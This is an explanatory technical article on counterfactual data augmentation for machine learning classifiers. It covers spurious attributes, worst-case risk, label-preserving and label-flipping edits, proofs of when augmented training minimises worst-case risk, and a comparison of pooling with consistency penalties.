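# Counterfactual data augmentation and robustness to changes in spurious attributes

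## What is counterfactual data augmentation?

Counterfactual data augmentation is the practice of adding edited copies of training examples to a machine learning model's training set. Each copy shows what the input would have been if one factor had been different, such as the same film review written about another genre, or the same cow standing on a beach instead of in a pasture. Developers use the method because models often learn to rely on properties of the input that happen to accompany the right answer in the training data, and then fail on data where they no longer do. Much of the theoretical work is about whether training on such copies is equivalent to preparing a model for the worst change those properties could undergo.

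### Why a classifier uses the word "horror"

In *Learning the Difference That Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) trained a linear classifier to tell favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones. Such a classifier gives each word a weight and adds the weights up. "Horror", "script" and "minutes" got large weights towards "unfavourable", while "romantic" and "lives" counted towards "favourable", although none of these words expresses an opinion of a film.

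Ordinary training adjusts a model to minimise its average error on the training examples, and this criterion doesn't distinguish between a word that expresses praise and one that tends to appear alongside it. Suppose a collection holds 500 unfavourable and 500 favourable reviews, and "horror" occurs in 400 of the unfavourable ones and 100 of the favourable ones. Suppose also that the words of praise and blame, taken alone, indicate the right label in 75% of reviews. A rule that labels every review with "horror" unfavourable and every other review favourable is right 80% of the time. If the two cues are independent within each class, no combination of them does better, because when they disagree, the label indicated by the presence or absence of "horror" is more likely to be right, by odds of 4 to 3. Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Machine Learning*, call this kind of reliance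 "a feature, not a bug". On data like the training data, a model that ignored the word would discard useful information.

Genre is a *spurious attribute* here, written C, which means a property of the input that is correlated with the label in the training data but whose relation to the label can change elsewhere. The *core feature*, X\*, is the part of the input whose relation to the label stays the same when the spurious attribute changes. Here it is the wording that expresses the reviewer's verdict. Feder, Keith and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing*, describe a classifier that reads patient records from several hospitals. The hospitals differ in how often they see a disease and in how their doctors write, so each hospital's writing style, including its formatting, helps predict the disease in the training data but not at a new hospital. A feature whose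 relation to the label varies is not always spurious. The survey gives the example of "boring", which may count more heavily against a book than against a kitchen appliance but bears directly on the verdict in both cases.

Image classifiers have the same problem. Kaddour and colleagues give the example of a commercial classifier that recognised cows on alpine pastures but missed them on a beach. In *To do(x) or not to do(x)* (2026), researchers created the problem on purpose by sampling chest X-rays so that the patient's sex correlated with pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs). They trained a classifier on this sample and tested it on data without the artificial correlation.

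### Worst-case risk

*Distribution shift* occurs when the data a model is used on follow a different probability distribution from its training data. The shifts that matter here come from *interventions*, which set a variable from outside and so break its usual dependence on its causes. In an example from Kaddour and colleagues, the barometer on an espresso machine normally shows the pressure in the boiler, but breaking the barometer and forcing its reading to zero doesn't change the pressure.

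Feder, Wald and colleagues (2023), in *Data Augmentations for Improved (Large) Language Model Generalization*, give a compact model of the situation. The label Y gives rise to the core feature X\*, and the core feature and the attribute C together produce the input X. The attribute also goes with the label, but that link can change. The set of distributions a model might face, $\mathcal{P}$, then contains every distribution of the form

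$$P(Y)\;P(X^* \mid Y)\;Q(C \mid Y)\;P(X \mid X^*, C),$$

where Q, the link between label and attribute, can be anything and the other three factors stay fixed. Film-makers may start producing excellent horror films, but people go on praising and damning in the same words. The *worst-case risk* of a model is its largest expected error over this set, and a robust learner looks for the model h that makes it smallest:

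$$\min_{h}\;\max_{P \in \mathcal{P}}\;\mathbb{E}_{P}\big[\ell(h(X), Y)\big].$$

Here ℓ is the loss, for instance 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. In the invented example, the set includes a distribution in which every favourable review mentions horror and no unfavourable one does. The genre rule gets every review in that distribution wrong, so its worst-case risk is 100%. A rule that uses only praise and blame gets 25% of reviews wrong under every distribution in the set. The genre rule therefore has a higher worst-case risk than the praise-and-blame rule, even though its average training error is lower, at 20% against 25%.

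In one member of the set, the *unconfounded distribution*, the attribute is independent of the label, so genre carries no information about the verdict. Under the assumptions of Feder, Wald and colleagues, the best classifier for that distribution also minimises the worst-case error over the whole set. This is the formal reason for balancing the data by editing them.

### What makes an edit counterfactual

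A counterfactual describes how a particular case would have turned out had something been different. Pearl (2013), in *Structural counterfactuals*, computes this outcome in three steps: infer the background conditions from the observations (abduction), change the variable in question (action), and recompute the outcome under the inferred conditions (prediction).

A classifier has to predict whether shoppers will find a product review helpful. One review they found helpful reads, "Love it: the case is 12 mm thick and weighs 90 grams." The reviewer's sentiment is spurious for this task, though it would be the core feature for predicting the star rating. In *Bias Challenges in Counterfactual Data Augmentation*, Mouli, Zhou and Ribeiro (2022) analyse a case with this structure, in which nine reviewers in ten are straightforward, one in ten is sarcastic, and as many like the product as dislike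 it. What would the reviewer have written if they had disliked the product?

The first step is abduction, which infers from the cheerful tone that the reviewer is either straightforward and likes the case, with probability 90%, or sarcastic and dislikes it, with probability 10%. The action step sets the sentiment to "dislike" and leaves the facts and the type of reviewer unchanged. The prediction step then gives "Hate it: the case is 12 mm thick and weighs 90 grams" with probability 90%. With probability 10% the sentence stays the same, because the sarcastic reviewer already disliked the case. If the action sets the sentiment to "like" instead, the sarcastic reviewer's sentence becomes neutral in this model, "The case is 12 mm thick and weighs 90 grams." All of these sentences keep the label "helpful". An editor who assumes every reviewer is straightforward will never write the neutral version.

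With U for the background conditions, Mouli and colleagues put the three steps into one formula, given here with C for the spurious attribute:

$$P\big(X(c) = x' \mid X = x\big) = \int P\big(X = x' \mid do(C = c),\, U = u\big)\; dP(U = u \mid X = x).$$

The last factor is the abduction, do(C = c) is the action, and the integral gives the prediction. Abduction distinguishes a counterfactual from an intervention alone. Setting the background to "beach" for cow pictures in general yields various cows on various beaches. The counterfactual for one photograph, as Kaddour and colleagues explain, should look identical to it except for the background. Pearl (2019), in *Sufficient Causes*, gives a starker example. When a player guesses the outcome of a fair coin toss, switching the guess does not change the chance of winning, yet a player who has just won knows that the other guess would have lost.

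Nobody knows the equations by which people write reviews, so in practice a *generator* (a person, a rule, a language model or an image model) replaces all three steps. It is often unclear what a correct edit would be. Feder, Keith and colleagues imagine converting a text from American to British English. "Colors" must become "colours", but whether "congress" should become "parliament" depends on whether the place of writing is supposed to affect the text's subject matter or only its spelling.

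### Edits that keep the label and edits that flip it

A *label-preserving edit* changes the spurious attribute and keeps the label. In text, "a gripping horror film" becomes "a gripping romance" and the review is still favourable. In an image, a cow is moved from a pasture to a beach and the label is still "cow". A *label-flipping edit* changes the core feature, and therefore the label, but keeps everything else the same. For example, "a gripping horror film" becomes "a tedious horror film", or a horse replaces the cow in the same pasture.

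If someone edits every review in the invented collection once, both procedures lead to the same counts.

| Number of reviews | Unfavourable, "horror" | Unfavourable, no "horror" | Favourable, "horror" | Favourable, no "horror" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 400 | 100 | 100 | 400 |
| Copies with the genre switched | 100 | 400 | 400 | 100 |
| Copies with the verdict reversed | 100 | 400 | 400 | 100 |
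| Originals plus either set of copies | 500 | 500 | 500 | 500 |

In the combined data, "horror" no longer predicts the label. However, the two procedures require different knowledge. To switch the genre, the editor must know that genre is the problem, whereas reversing the verdict only requires knowing what a verdict looks like. When the editor reverses the verdict, every property left unchanged, including ones nobody has thought of, appears equally often with both labels. Kaushik and colleagues explain that "horror" and "romantic" stopped predicting the verdict in their combined data because their editors had no reason to change these words when reversing it.

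Recent systems use both kinds. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025), a language model writes label-flipping edits for natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The model rewrites the first sentence but not the second, so a two-word phrase that used to predict the label now occurs with conflicting labels. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) keeps only edits that preserve the label. An image generator tries to turn a picture into one of another class, and a "teacher", human or automatic, checks which features changed. The procedure adds the edited picture to the training set under the original label if only spurious features changed, and discards it if the causal feature changed.

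### From swapped pronouns to rewritten reviews

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2018) named the method in *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing*. They studied models that work out which noun a pronoun refers to, and found that these models linked some occupations more strongly to one gender's pronouns. For each training text, they added a copy with the gendered words swapped and kept the correct answer the same. For example, they added "the doctor ran because she is late" alongside "the doctor ran because he is late". Formally, an edit c turns a data set D into D ∪ {(c(x), y) : (x, y) ∈ D}. For one model, this cut their measure of occupational bias by 66%, while the accuracy score barely changed, from 67.2 to 67.4.

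Swapping every gendered word using a dictionary of word pairs can produce nonsense. For instance, "she gave birth" becomes "he gave birth", an example that *Mitigating Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* (2019) takes from earlier work. To avoid nonsensical sentences about people such as Queen Elizabeth, Lu and colleagues did not swap gendered words that referred to a named person. In *It's All in the Name*, Hall Maudslay, Gonen and colleagues (2019) noticed that, under this exception, a text that describes Tom as a powerful executive and calls him "he" in the next sentence enters the training set twice, unchanged, which strengthens the association it should have weakened. They therefore swapped first names as well, pairing 2,500 male names with female names that were similar in frequency and in how strongly they were associated with one gender. They also suggested swapping each document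 with probability one half instead of duplicating it, because duplication gives almost every word an even count, which natural text does not have.

In languages with grammatical gender, changing the gender of one noun can require changing other words too. Making the Spanish "el ingeniero experto" feminine changes all three words. In *Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Mitigating Gender Stereotypes in Languages with Rich Morphology*, Zmigrod, Mielke and colleagues (2019) analysed each sentence, changed the gender of one noun, inferred which other words had to agree with it, and reinflected those words. Across four languages, the edited texts reduced gender stereotyping in language models by a factor of 2.5 on average.

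All this work used label-preserving edits to a single attribute specified in advance. In the same year, Kaushik and colleagues instead paid crowd workers to make label-flipping edits. The workers could freely rewrite film reviews and sentence pairs so that a different label applied, but had to keep the text coherent and avoid unnecessary changes.

### Three yardsticks

Studies of edited training data report success in three ways that are easy to run together.

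*Accuracy on edited test items* is the share of edited examples, held back from training, that a model labels correctly. Feder, Keith and colleagues distinguish invariance tests, which use label-preserving edits and check that the model's answer stays the same, from sensitivity tests, which use label-flipping edits and check that it changes. Both results are averages over the edits someone chose to make. Even if label-preserving edits were flawless and covered every value of the attribute equally often, they would measure error on the unconfounded distribution, where the genre rule is wrong half the time, although its worst-case risk is 100%. Edits can also leave traces. BERT, a language model from 2018, distinguished Kaushik and colleagues' original reviews from the revised ones with 77.3% accuracy, so a model trained on some edits may do well on others partly because it has learned the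 editors' habits.

*Out-of-domain accuracy* is accuracy on data from a source not used in training, such as product reviews for a classifier trained on film reviews. It may not rise when accuracy on edited items does. Kaushik and colleagues trained a classifier built on ELMo, another language model of that period, on originals and revisions together. It labelled 92.0% of revised film reviews correctly, compared with 61.1% after training on the same number of originals. On Amazon reviews, accuracy was slightly lower with the combined data, at 78.4% compared with 79.1%. Out-of-domain tests cover only one or a few distributions, which are not chosen as the worst case. Topic, vocabulary and length change along with the spurious attribute. The attribute may even keep its old relation to the label, in which case the test does not penalise a model that relies on it.

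*Worst-group accuracy* is the lowest accuracy over the combinations of label and spurious attribute. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) is a standard reference for it. One of its data sets, Waterbirds, shows water birds and land birds against water and land, which makes four groups, and the group that counts is the one the model handles worst. This yardstick comes closest to worst-case risk, and in the model of Feder, Wald and colleagues one can write down the relation exactly. Let e(y, c) be the error rate among examples with label y and attribute c. Interventions on the attribute change how common each group is within its label but leave these error rates alone, so the worst distribution puts all examples of each label into that label's worst group:

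$$\max_{P \in \mathcal{P}} \text{risk}(h) = \sum_{y} P(y)\,\max_{c}\, e(y, c).$$

Suppose a model errs on 40% of favourable reviews that mention horror, on 10% of unfavourable reviews that do not, and less often on the other two groups. If each label has equally many reviews, the model's worst-case risk is 25%, while its worst-group error is 40% (an accuracy of 60%). Worst-group error is thus an upper bound on worst-case risk, and the two are equal when the worst group for each label has the same error rate. The bound covers only the attributes used to group the test data, so a model can have the same error rate on all four groups of Waterbirds and still depend on the lighting.

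## When does training on edited examples minimise worst-case risk?

Training on edited examples lowers a model's average error over the edits, but a low average error doesn't guarantee a low worst-case risk. Under certain assumptions about how the data are generated, however, the classifier with the lowest average error on perfectly edited data also has the lowest worst-case risk. Makar, Packer and colleagues (2021) proved this in *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels* for a method that reweights training examples. Feder, Wald and colleagues applied the result to counterfactual data augmentation.

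### The augmented risk

The main example from Feder, Wald and colleagues is a classifier that diagnoses patients from clinical notes. The input X is the note, the label Y is the patient's condition, and the attribute C is the caregiver who wrote the note. The core feature X\* is everything in the note about the condition that does not depend on the caregiver's style. Hospitals often send patients with certain conditions to certain caregivers, which links style to condition in the training data.

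The set $\mathcal{P}$ defined earlier contains one distribution for every way of assigning the K caregivers to conditions, from random assignment to one caregiver per condition. The model also assumes that some function e recovers the core feature from the note, so X\* = e(X).

Now suppose that someone could obtain, for each of N patients, the note x<sub>i</sub>(c) that each caregiver c would have written. The *augmented risk* of a classifier h is its average loss over all of these notes, each with its patient's original label:

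$$\hat{R}_{\text{aug}}(h) = \frac{1}{NK}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{c=1}^{K} \ell\big(h(x_i(c)),\, y_i\big).$$

With 1,000 patients and eight caregivers, the average runs over 8,000 notes. As the number of patients grows, the augmented risk approaches the risk under the unconfounded distribution, written $P_\perp$, in which every caregiver is equally likely whatever the condition:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{K}\sum_{c}\ell\big(h(X(c)), Y\big)\Big] = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{c}\mathbb{E}_{P(\cdot\,\mid\,do(C=c))}\big[\ell(h(X),Y)\big] = R_{P_\perp}(h).$$

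The first equality holds because a perfect edit is the note that would have resulted if caregiver c had been assigned, and the assignment does not change the patient's condition. The second holds because mixing the K assignments equally gives the distribution $P_\perp$. When the edits are imperfect, the first equality fails, and Feder, Wald and colleagues bound the resulting error by the distance between the edited notes and the true counterfactual ones.

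### The proof

Consider first a classifier that uses only the core feature, so that h(x) = g(e(x)) for some function g. Whether it makes a mistake depends only on X\* and Y, and its error rate is

$$R_P(h) = \sum_{y,\,x^*} P(y)\,P(x^*\mid y)\;\mathbf{1}[g(x^*)\neq y].$$

The relation Q(C | Y) between caregiver and condition does not appear in this sum. Interventions on the caregiver change nothing else, so the classifier has the same error rate under every distribution in $\mathcal{P}$.

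The next step is to show that the best classifier under $P_\perp$ has this form. Let u(c) be the probability of caregiver c under $P_\perp$, and take a note x with core feature x\* = e(x). Then

$$P_\perp(y, x) = P(y)\,P(x^*\mid y)\,\sum_c u(c)\,P(x\mid x^*, c).$$

The sum over caregivers does not depend on y, so it cancels when we compute the probability of each condition given the note, which leaves P(y | x\*). The best classifier, h\*, picks the condition with the highest P(y | e(x)) and ignores the style. On the training data, P(c | y) would replace u(c), so the sum would depend on y and style would influence the best guess. The sum cancels for any u(c) that doesn't depend on y. Feder, Wald and colleagues make the caregivers equally likely for simplicity, while Makar and colleagues keep each attribute value as common as it is in the training data.

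The worst-case guarantee now takes one line. For any classifier h,

$$\max_{P\in\mathcal{P}} R_P(h) \;\geq\; R_{P_\perp}(h) \;\geq\; R_{P_\perp}(h^*) \;=\; \max_{P\in\mathcal{P}} R_P(h^*).$$

The maximum on the left is at least the risk under $P_\perp$, because $P_\perp$ is in the set. No classifier has lower risk than h\* under $P_\perp$, and h\* has the same error rate under every distribution in the set, so no classifier has a lower worst-case risk than h\*.

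This result applies to the best of all possible classifiers, given unlimited data. A model too simple to compute e may minimise its average error on the edited notes by relying partly on style, and the argument then gives no bound on its worst-case risk.

### An example with two cues

Suppose both labels are equally common and each input contains two binary cues that are independent given the label. The core feature agrees with the label 80% of the time, and the attribute C agrees with the label 90% of the time in the training data. The table counts 1,000 such examples and one copy of each in which an editor has flipped C.

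| Number of examples | Both cues agree with the label | Only the core feature agrees | Only C agrees | Neither agrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 720 | 80 | 180 | 20 |
| Copies with C flipped | 80 | 720 | 20 | 180 |
| Together | 800 | 800 | 200 | 200 |

When the cues point to different labels in the originals, C is right in 180 cases and the core feature in 80. The most accurate rule therefore always follows C and is right 90% of the time. If an intervention makes C disagree with the label in every case, its accuracy falls to 0%.

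In the combined data, C agrees with the label in exactly half of the examples. When the cues conflict, the core feature is now right in 800 cases and C in 200, so the most accurate rule follows the core feature and is right 80% of the time. Interventions on C can change whether C agrees with the label but not whether the core feature does, so the rule's accuracy stays at 80% under every intervention. However, training on the combined data lowers accuracy by ten percentage points wherever the old relation between C and the label persists.

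The edits matter here only because C is the stronger cue. If C agreed with the label 70% of the time, ordinary training would already follow the core feature. This example also doesn't need perfect balance. If the editor flips C in copies of only 150 randomly chosen originals, the core feature is expected to be right in 188 of the cases where the two conflict and C in 183, which is enough for training to choose the core feature. Partial balance is not enough for a model that weighs many graded cues, because it will give some weight to any cue that still carries a little information.

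### Edits that flip the label

Label-flipping edits remove the correlation between C and the label, as they did for "horror". C agreed with the original label in 900 of the 1,000 examples, so it agrees with the new label in only 100 of the edited copies. In the combined data, C agrees with the label in 1,000 of 2,000 examples, or 50%.

A short calculation shows why every attribute that the editor leaves alone becomes independent of the label. Let p be the share of label 1 in the original data. In the combined data, the examples with label 1 consist of originals with that label, in proportion p, and rewritten examples that used to have label 0, in proportion 1 − p. The distribution of C among them is

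$$p\,P(c\mid Y=1) + (1-p)\,P(c\mid Y=0) = P(c),$$

and the same calculation gives P(c) for label 0. For a linear model trained on people's choices between pairs of answers, *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) has a related theorem: given enough edits to the core attributes, the bound on the error in the learned weights does not depend on the number of spurious attributes.

However, flipping labels changes how common each label is, and Feder, Wald and colleagues take these frequencies as fixed in their Lemma 1. Suppose 90% of film reviews in a collection are favourable, and the words of praise and blame indicate the right verdict 80% of the time. Even a review with words of blame is then more likely to be favourable, by odds of 18 to 8. The best classifier therefore calls every review favourable and errs on 10% of them, however the genre changes. After one label-flipping edit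 per review, half of the combined collection is unfavourable. A classifier trained on it follows the words and errs on 20% of real reviews. Its error does not depend on the genre either, but it is twice that of the best classifier. Weighting the examples to restore the original label frequencies fixes this.

Editors may also express the new verdict more clearly than real reviewers do. If the core feature agrees with the label in every rewritten copy of the two-cue example, it agrees in 90% of the combined data but in only 80% of real inputs. The classifier then correctly relies on the core feature over the spurious one, but it becomes overconfident.

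### Where the average and the worst case part

The proof requires the core feature to be equally reliable under every value of C. Suppose instead that C is the place of publication, and that words of praise and blame agree with the verdict in 90% of magazine reviews but only 60% of reviews on a forum where sarcasm is common. An editor rewrites each review as it would have appeared in the other place. A classifier that follows these words misclassifies 25% of the balanced data, halfway between 10% and 40%, but it misclassifies 40% of future reviews if they all come from the forum.

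With equally common verdicts and no other cue, this classifier still has the lowest possible worst-case risk, because no rule can have an error rate below 40% on the forum, although the figure of 25% understates that risk. Adding another cue can lead training to choose the wrong classifier for the worst case. Suppose many reviews close with "see it" or "skip it", this advice agrees with the verdict 70% of the time in both places, and nothing in the text reveals where it appeared. If the cues are independent given the verdict and the place, minimising average error on the balanced data favours the words of praise and blame, which are wrong 25% of the time, over the closing advice, which is wrong 30% of the time. Minimising worst-case error favours the advice, because its error rate stays at 30% while that of the words rises to 40%.

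### What the guarantee leaves out

The set $\mathcal{P}$ does not include changes in how common each label is. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) explains why these changes cause difficulty in tasks where the label causes the features. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of a label given the text is proportional to P(X | Y) P(Y), so the best prediction depends on P(Y) even if P(X | Y) stays the same. A classifier's error rate can change too. If it misclassifies 10% of favourable reviews and 30% of unfavourable ones, its error rate is 20% on a balanced collection but 28% on one that is 90% unfavourable.

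This restriction excludes some of the cases that motivate the theory. In *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026) prove that if a classifier is trained on documents from several sources and its answers do not depend on the source, its risk stays constant when the link between source and label changes, provided that P(Y) stays the same. One of their examples is a classifier that looks for mentions of substance abuse in notes from two clinical sites. One site first selects its patients so that such mentions are frequent, then switches to its ordinary patients, while the other site does not change. Mentions then become rarer overall, unless the share of notes from each site shifts to compensate, so P(Y) changes and the theorem does not apply.

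The core feature may also change its relation to the label, for instance when reviewers adopt new words of praise. A theorem by Bai, Currie and colleagues (2025), in *GRIT*, separates a related kind of change from those that edits can address. They work with pairs of inputs that should receive the same answer, such as one bird in front of two backgrounds, and divide the features into a stable part, which keeps its relation to the label, and an unstable part. For a linear model with weights w, they bound the risk on new data by three terms:

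$$R_{\text{new}}(w) \;\leq\; R_{\text{train}}(w) + B(w) + \mathbb{E}\,\big|w^{\top}\Delta\big|.$$

B(w) measures the effect of a change in how common each stable feature is, and Δ is the shift in the unstable features. Pairs show which directions Δ can take, so a learner can reduce the last term by making its weights insensitive to those directions, but the pairs give no protection against B(w).

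The guarantee also does not extend to values of C that are missing from the training data. If a classifier is trained on notes in the styles of eight caregivers, the guarantee covers different mixtures of those styles, but the classifier may fail on the style of a ninth. Wang and Veitch (2022), in *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning*, therefore require the edits to produce every possible value of the attribute. They add that deep networks sometimes memorise the transformations used in training and fail on others.

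Label-preserving edits do nothing about attributes that nobody has listed. If favourable reviews tend to be longer as well as romantic and the editor changes only the genre, length still predicts the verdict. Ilse, Tomczak and Forré (2021) describe the requirement for images in *Selecting Data Augmentation for Simulating Interventions*. Editing the finished picture must give the same result as changing the features behind it before the picture was taken:

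$$\text{aug}\big(f(h_C, h_Y)\big) = f\big(do(h_C),\, h_Y\big),$$

where f produces the picture, h<sub>C</sub> stands for the features that the attribute causes, and h<sub>Y</sub> for those that the label causes. As they point out, there is usually no way to confirm that an edit reaches all of h<sub>C</sub>. They therefore compare edits indirectly. For each type of edit, they train a second classifier to predict the source of the edited pictures, and they choose the type that makes this prediction least accurate. An edit that destroys the core feature as well could also pass this test, so it does not establish that the edit is a valid counterfactual.

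The theorem of Bai and colleagues similarly requires that the pairs together span every unstable direction, and its bound depends on the direction in which they vary least. Thousands of pairs that differ only in background provide no information about an object that usually appears next to the one to be classified. On UrbanCars, a data set of car pictures in which both the background and a second object correlate with the label, using pairs of both types gave higher worst-group accuracy than using either type alone.

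Finally, the core feature has to be recoverable from the input. Suppose one caregiver records a certain symptom whenever it is present, and another records it only half the time. A note that doesn't mention the symptom is weaker evidence of health if the second caregiver wrote it. No function e can recover the symptom from every note, and the best classifier on the balanced data should take the writer into account. Its error rate will depend on who writes the notes, even if every edit is perfect.

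### When the features cause the label

In the clinical notes and film reviews, the label comes first and shapes the text. When the task is to predict whether shoppers will find a product review helpful, the order is reversed, because they decide after reading it. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, examine both directions. They call a classifier f *counterfactually invariant* to an attribute C if changing the attribute never changes its answer:

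$$f\big(X(c)\big) = f\big(X(c')\big) \quad \text{for all values } c, c',$$

except on a set of cases with probability zero. As before, X(c) is the counterfactual input for attribute value c. A classifier that gives the same answer to every input satisfies this definition, so the aim is to find the invariant classifier with the lowest risk.

When the label causes the features and P(Y) stays the same, the invariant classifier with the lowest risk on the training data also has the lowest risk among invariant classifiers on any data where only the non-causal link between C and Y has changed. This is because P(X\* | Y) also stays the same, where X\* is the part of the input that C does not affect, so by Bayes' theorem P(Y | X\*) does too.

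When the features cause the label, Veitch and colleagues need further assumptions. The association between attribute and label must be *purely spurious*, which means that once X\* and C are known, the rest of the input adds no information about the label. What else the guarantee needs depends on where the association comes from. It may result from selection, for example if a data set leaves out products with few reviews. In that case, no further assumption about the label is necessary. Or a common cause may be responsible. Perhaps buyers of books write more cheerfully than buyers of electronics, and readers of book reviews are also quicker to click "helpful". The guarantee then requires the common cause U to add a separate contribution to the label:

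$$Y = g(X^*) + \tilde{g}(U) + \text{noise}.$$

Suppose that technical detail makes electronics reviews more helpful to readers and book reviews less helpful. The overall relation between detail and helpfulness then depends on the mix of products. If that mix changes, a classifier cannot learn the new relation from the old data, even if it ignores sentiment perfectly.

The causal direction between label and features also determines which independence condition an invariant classifier must satisfy. If the label causes the features, the classifier's predictions must be independent of the attribute within each class. If the features cause the label and a common cause links the label to the attribute, the predictions must be independent of the attribute overall. These two conditions usually conflict. Veitch and colleagues tested them by training BERT on Amazon clothing reviews, with the star rating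 as the spurious attribute. One task was to predict whether a product had the category tag "Clothing", which affects the review text. The other was to predict helpfulness votes, which the text affects. In the training data, the binary label matched the rating 30% of the time. When it matched 80% of the time in the test data, the ordinary helpfulness classifier did worse than chance. For each task, the most robust models came from a training penalty that enforced the kind of independence suited to the task's causal direction. On the category task, penalising the other kind of dependence made models more sensitive to swapped positive and negative adjectives.

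Perfect edits remove the need to choose between these tests. Wang and Veitch prove that a learner recovers the lowest-risk invariant classifier in either causal direction if the association is purely spurious and the edits keep the label and produce every value of the attribute. One still needs to know the causal direction to decide whether that classifier will perform well on new data.

A close counterpart of Lemma 1 holds for features that cause a numerical outcome. *A causal framework for distribution generalization* (2020) considers the case where features and outcome share a hidden common cause. It shows that the true causal function has the lowest worst-case risk if the possible interventions on the features include suitable ones that remove the hidden cause's influence. As with Lemma 1, the argument relies on a member of the set in which the misleading association is absent.

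Edits can only partly create such an intervention. In *An Analysis of Causal Effect Estimation using Outcome Invariant Data Augmentation*, Akbar, Kilbertus and colleagues (2025) show that randomly changing inputs in ways that leave the outcome unchanged is equivalent to intervening on how the inputs arise. This reduces the bias from a hidden common cause when the changes affect the spurious features. They also analyse a method that in effect searches for the most damaging combination of edits instead of averaging over random ones, and prove that in a linear setting it can reduce the bias more than plain augmentation does.

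### When invariance discards useful evidence

Even with perfect edits, an invariant classifier does not always minimise worst-case risk. Veitch and colleagues prove that it does if, in addition to the conditions above, the association is purely spurious and every attribute value occurs with more than one label. If the association is not purely spurious, an invariant classifier can ignore evidence that is useful in every setting.

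One of their counterexamples has an input that equals 1 only when both the label and the attribute equal 1. Suppose, for example, that "hilarious" is the only informative word in a collection of reviews, and that reviewers use it in every favourable review of a comedy and nowhere else. An invariant classifier has to ignore the word, because changing the genre removes it. If half the reviews are favourable, this classifier gives every review a 50% chance of being favourable. A rule that raises this to 100% when "hilarious" appears, and keeps it at 50% otherwise, is never worse under any relation between genre and verdict, and is better whenever the word occurs.

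Training on edited copies leads to neither of these classifiers. If each review appears once as a comedy review and once as a review of another genre, half of the favourable versions contain "hilarious" and none of the unfavourable ones do. One third of the texts without the word are favourable, so a model trained to give probabilities learns to give those texts a one-third chance of being favourable. If people then stop reviewing comedies, half of the texts without the word are favourable. The model's average log loss (the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the right label) is then 0.75, compared with 0.69 for a model that always predicts 50%. The edits in this example are perfect and the model minimises the average loss on them, yet its worst-case loss is higher than that of a constant guess. Wang and Veitch note that a learner can still obtain the invariant classifier here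 by requiring identical internal representations for all versions of an input, but that classifier would again ignore "hilarious".

*Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets* (Kühne, Schur and Peters, 2026) gives more general conditions for when a predictor should ignore such evidence. It considers people who change their own features in response to a predictor, such as a driver who picks a different car colour to get a cheaper insurance quote. Its robust predictor uses the causes of the outcome, the effects of the outcome that these interventions cannot influence, and the other causes of those effects. One set of sufficient conditions for this predictor to have the lowest worst-case risk among all predictors closely resembles the role of $P_\perp$ in Lemma 1. For every possible distribution, the interventions must be able to produce another that has the same distribution of the features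 the predictor uses, but in which the remaining features carry no additional information about the outcome.

If they are not, excluding those features can be a mistake. In one example by Kühne and colleagues, the outcome is a fair coin toss. A feature equals the outcome when an attribute is 0, and has the wrong value with probability p, below one half, when the attribute is 1. Interventions can change the attribute, and with it the feature's reliability, so the robust predictor ignores both and always predicts 0.5, with a mean squared error of 0.25. However the attribute changes, a predictor that uses the feature has an error of at most p(1 − p), or 0.09 if p is 10%. In the paper's simulations, a predictor that used every variable performed well while interventions were weak, but its error rose sharply as they grew stronger.

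## Is it better to add the edited examples or to penalise differing answers?

Lemma 1 describes a developer who adds every edited copy to the training set and then trains as usual. This method, called *pooling*, discards the record of which copy came from which original. Methods that keep that record can make better use of the same edits, especially when the edits are few or leave the data unbalanced.

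### Pooling and consistency penalties

Suppose each example x<sub>i</sub> has one label-preserving edit x′<sub>i</sub>. Pooling minimises the total loss on both versions:

$$\sum_i \Big[\ell\big(h(x_i), y_i\big) + \ell\big(h(x'_i), y_i\big)\Big].$$

A *consistency penalty* uses the edit only for comparison. Let s be the score that the classifier h turns into an answer. The developer then minimises

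$$\sum_i \ell\big(h(x_i), y_i\big) + \lambda \sum_i \big(s(x_i) - s(x'_i)\big)^2,$$

where λ sets the weight of the penalty. Some versions compare the model's internal representations instead of its scores. The second sum contains no labels, so it can also include unlabelled examples.

Both methods lead to the same classifier if the edits are perfect and cover every attribute value, the data are unlimited, and the penalty is heavy enough to rule out any difference between answers. A classifier that ignores the caregiver's style has the same error rate on the original notes as on balanced ones, so the best such classifier is the one in Lemma 1. With a lighter penalty, relying on style can still improve the penalised objective, because its accuracy term uses only the original, unbalanced notes.

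The methods differ when data are limited. Yang, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *Sample Efficiency of Data Augmentation Consistency Regularization*, compare them for linear regression with d features, N examples and noise of variance σ². The edits disturb d<sub>aug</sub> dimensions of the input without affecting the outcome. The expected error beyond the unavoidable minimum, averaged over originals and copies, is

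$$\frac{(d - d_{\text{aug}})\,\sigma^2}{N} \;\text{ with an infinitely heavy penalty,}\qquad \frac{(d - d_{\text{aug}} + d')\,\sigma^2}{N} \;\text{ with pooling,}$$

where d′ lies between 0 and d<sub>aug</sub> and depends on the edits. In one of their simulations, N is 50, σ² is 1, and 25 of 30 features are irrelevant. If the edits change all 25, the excess error is 0.10 with the penalty, and the formula allows anything from 0.10 to 0.60 with pooling.

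Their edits double some irrelevant features and flip the sign of others, which helps explain d′. If an edit flips the sign of every irrelevant feature and keeps the outcome, any chance correlation between those features and the noise cancels in the pooled data. Doubling the features doesn't cancel the correlation, so pooled regression still gives them some weight. The penalty removes that weight with either kind of edit, because both change the features while keeping the outcome the same.

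A heavy penalty is risky when edits change the right answer, because it forces the model to ignore whatever the edit altered. Yang and colleagues therefore use a finite penalty weight, λ, in this case. In a simulation where the edits disturbed 24 dimensions when only 20 could safely be disturbed, the best weight was 3.2, and at that weight the penalty still gave a lower error than pooling.

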